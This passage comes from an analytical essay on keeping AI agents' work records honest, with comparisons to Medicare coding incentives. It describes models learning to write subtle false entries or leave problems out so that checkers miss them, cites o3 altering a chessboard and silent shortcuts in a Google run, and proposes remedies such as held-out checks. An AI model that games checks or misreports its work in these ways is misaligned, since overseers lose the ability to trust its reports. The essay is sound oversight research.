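Combining a huge penalty with very few checks could make records less useful, even though the table seems to support it. A checker may not be able to tell a lie from an honest mistake, so both would be penalised. The writer's safest response would be to avoid any statement that could prove false. For example, the writer might report that "invoices appear substantially complete", which is hard to penalise but nearly useless to the finance team.

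The formula also assumes that every false entry is equally profitable and equally likely to be caught, that the writer can't predict which entries the overseer will check, and that the writer responds only to the average reward. Many people, however, would refuse to falsify a chart however large the reward. A model in use may not respond to q at all, because being caught doesn't change how it behaves later unless its developer trains it further. For agents, the formula therefore describes which habits training will strengthen, and is less useful for predicting what an agent will decide in the middle of a job.

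### What training on caught entries teaches

The most dangerous assumption is that all false entries are equally easy to catch. Suppose a model in training writes 100 false entries. Eighty are crude, such as a claim to have run a count that isn't in the transcript, and the checker catches 40 of them. Twenty are subtle, such as a guess written as a fact, and the checker catches one.

The checker has caught 41% overall, about double the 20% threshold. But with g = 1 and L = 4, a crude entry loses 1.5 points on average, while a subtle one gains 0.75. Training on these scores discourages the first kind and rewards the second. The best and worst results might look like this:

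| | Before training | Model drops the crude entries | Model makes every entry subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entries | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Caught | 41 | 1 | 5 |
| Not caught | 59 | 19 | 95 |

In both cases, the overseer sees the number of caught entries fall by more than 85%. The records have become much more reliable in one case and much less reliable in the other, but the overseer can't tell which from that count. In Google's run, visible signs of shortcuts similarly declined while silent shortcuts increased.

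A model may gain even more by leaving something out, because an omission leaves no false entry to check. A penalty that applies only to false entries could therefore teach the model to report fewer problems.

### Paying for results

The most direct remedy is to reward the result instead of the entries. The manager could judge the billing job by an independent count of the records and by whether customers get correct bills. The agent would then gain nothing by writing "complete" early, as long as the manager doesn't rely on the agent's record to measure the result.

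Judging agents by results also has problems. A customer may take a month to notice a bill in the wrong currency, which is too late to prevent the damage and slow for training. Results are also unreliable if the agent can alter the measurement, as o3 did when it altered the chessboard. And some payments have to depend on a record. If Medicare paid insurers the same amount for every patient, they would have a reason to avoid sick people.

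If entries must affect a grade or payment, giving less weight to the ones that are easiest to inflate helps. Geruso recommended this for Medicare in 2015. From 2024 to 2026, Medicare phased in a new payment formula that removed some diagnoses private plans reported unusually often and limited how much others could add. MedPAC applied both formulas to scores for 2024 and found that private plans' excess would be about 18% under the old one and 9% under the new one. The new formula halved the effect on payment but did not make the diagnoses more accurate. For agents, a developer could base approval on a verifier's counts and give no credit for the number of risks listed.

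### Separate authors and links to evidence

Having someone else write the record helps only if that person has nothing to gain from a flattering entry. Health insurers already have people other than the treating doctor search old charts for diagnoses that doctors didn't submit. They also arrange health assessments that find more. The insurers benefit from the diagnoses added in these ways. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropic organisation, cites a MedPAC finding that chart searches and health assessments account for about half of the extra coding.

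A verifier for agents can have the same conflict of interest. If its developer scores it by how many jobs finish, it will learn to approve jobs. The developer should instead score it on whether its approvals and rejections are correct, using cases where someone has independently established the answer.

Medicare will soon require something like an evidence pointer. Under the *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a diagnosis from a chart review will no longer raise the payment to an insurer unless the insurer links it to a specific encounter with the patient. The rule makes an exception for people who change insurers. CMS expects it to lower payments by about 1.5%.

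The research institute Brookings (2026) warns that insurers may recapture many of these diagnoses in other ways. A link also shows only that an encounter took place. The diagnosis may still be wrong, just as a pointer to line 41211 would lead only to the billing agent's guess.

### Checks that training never sees

Comparing the record with the transcript at random points makes up for some of this, because the agent can't prepare particular entries for inspection. The overseer has to look for omissions as well as false entries, because otherwise it will still be safer for the agent to hide a problem by leaving it out than by misreporting it.

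How the developer uses the results matters as much as the number of checks. If the developer trains the model on every false entry the checks find, the model may learn what the checker can recognise. The developer could instead train on the results of some checks and reserve others, which use different methods, only for measuring how often entries are false. If the training checks find fewer false entries over time while the reserved checks find as many as before, the model has probably learned to satisfy the training checks without becoming more honest.
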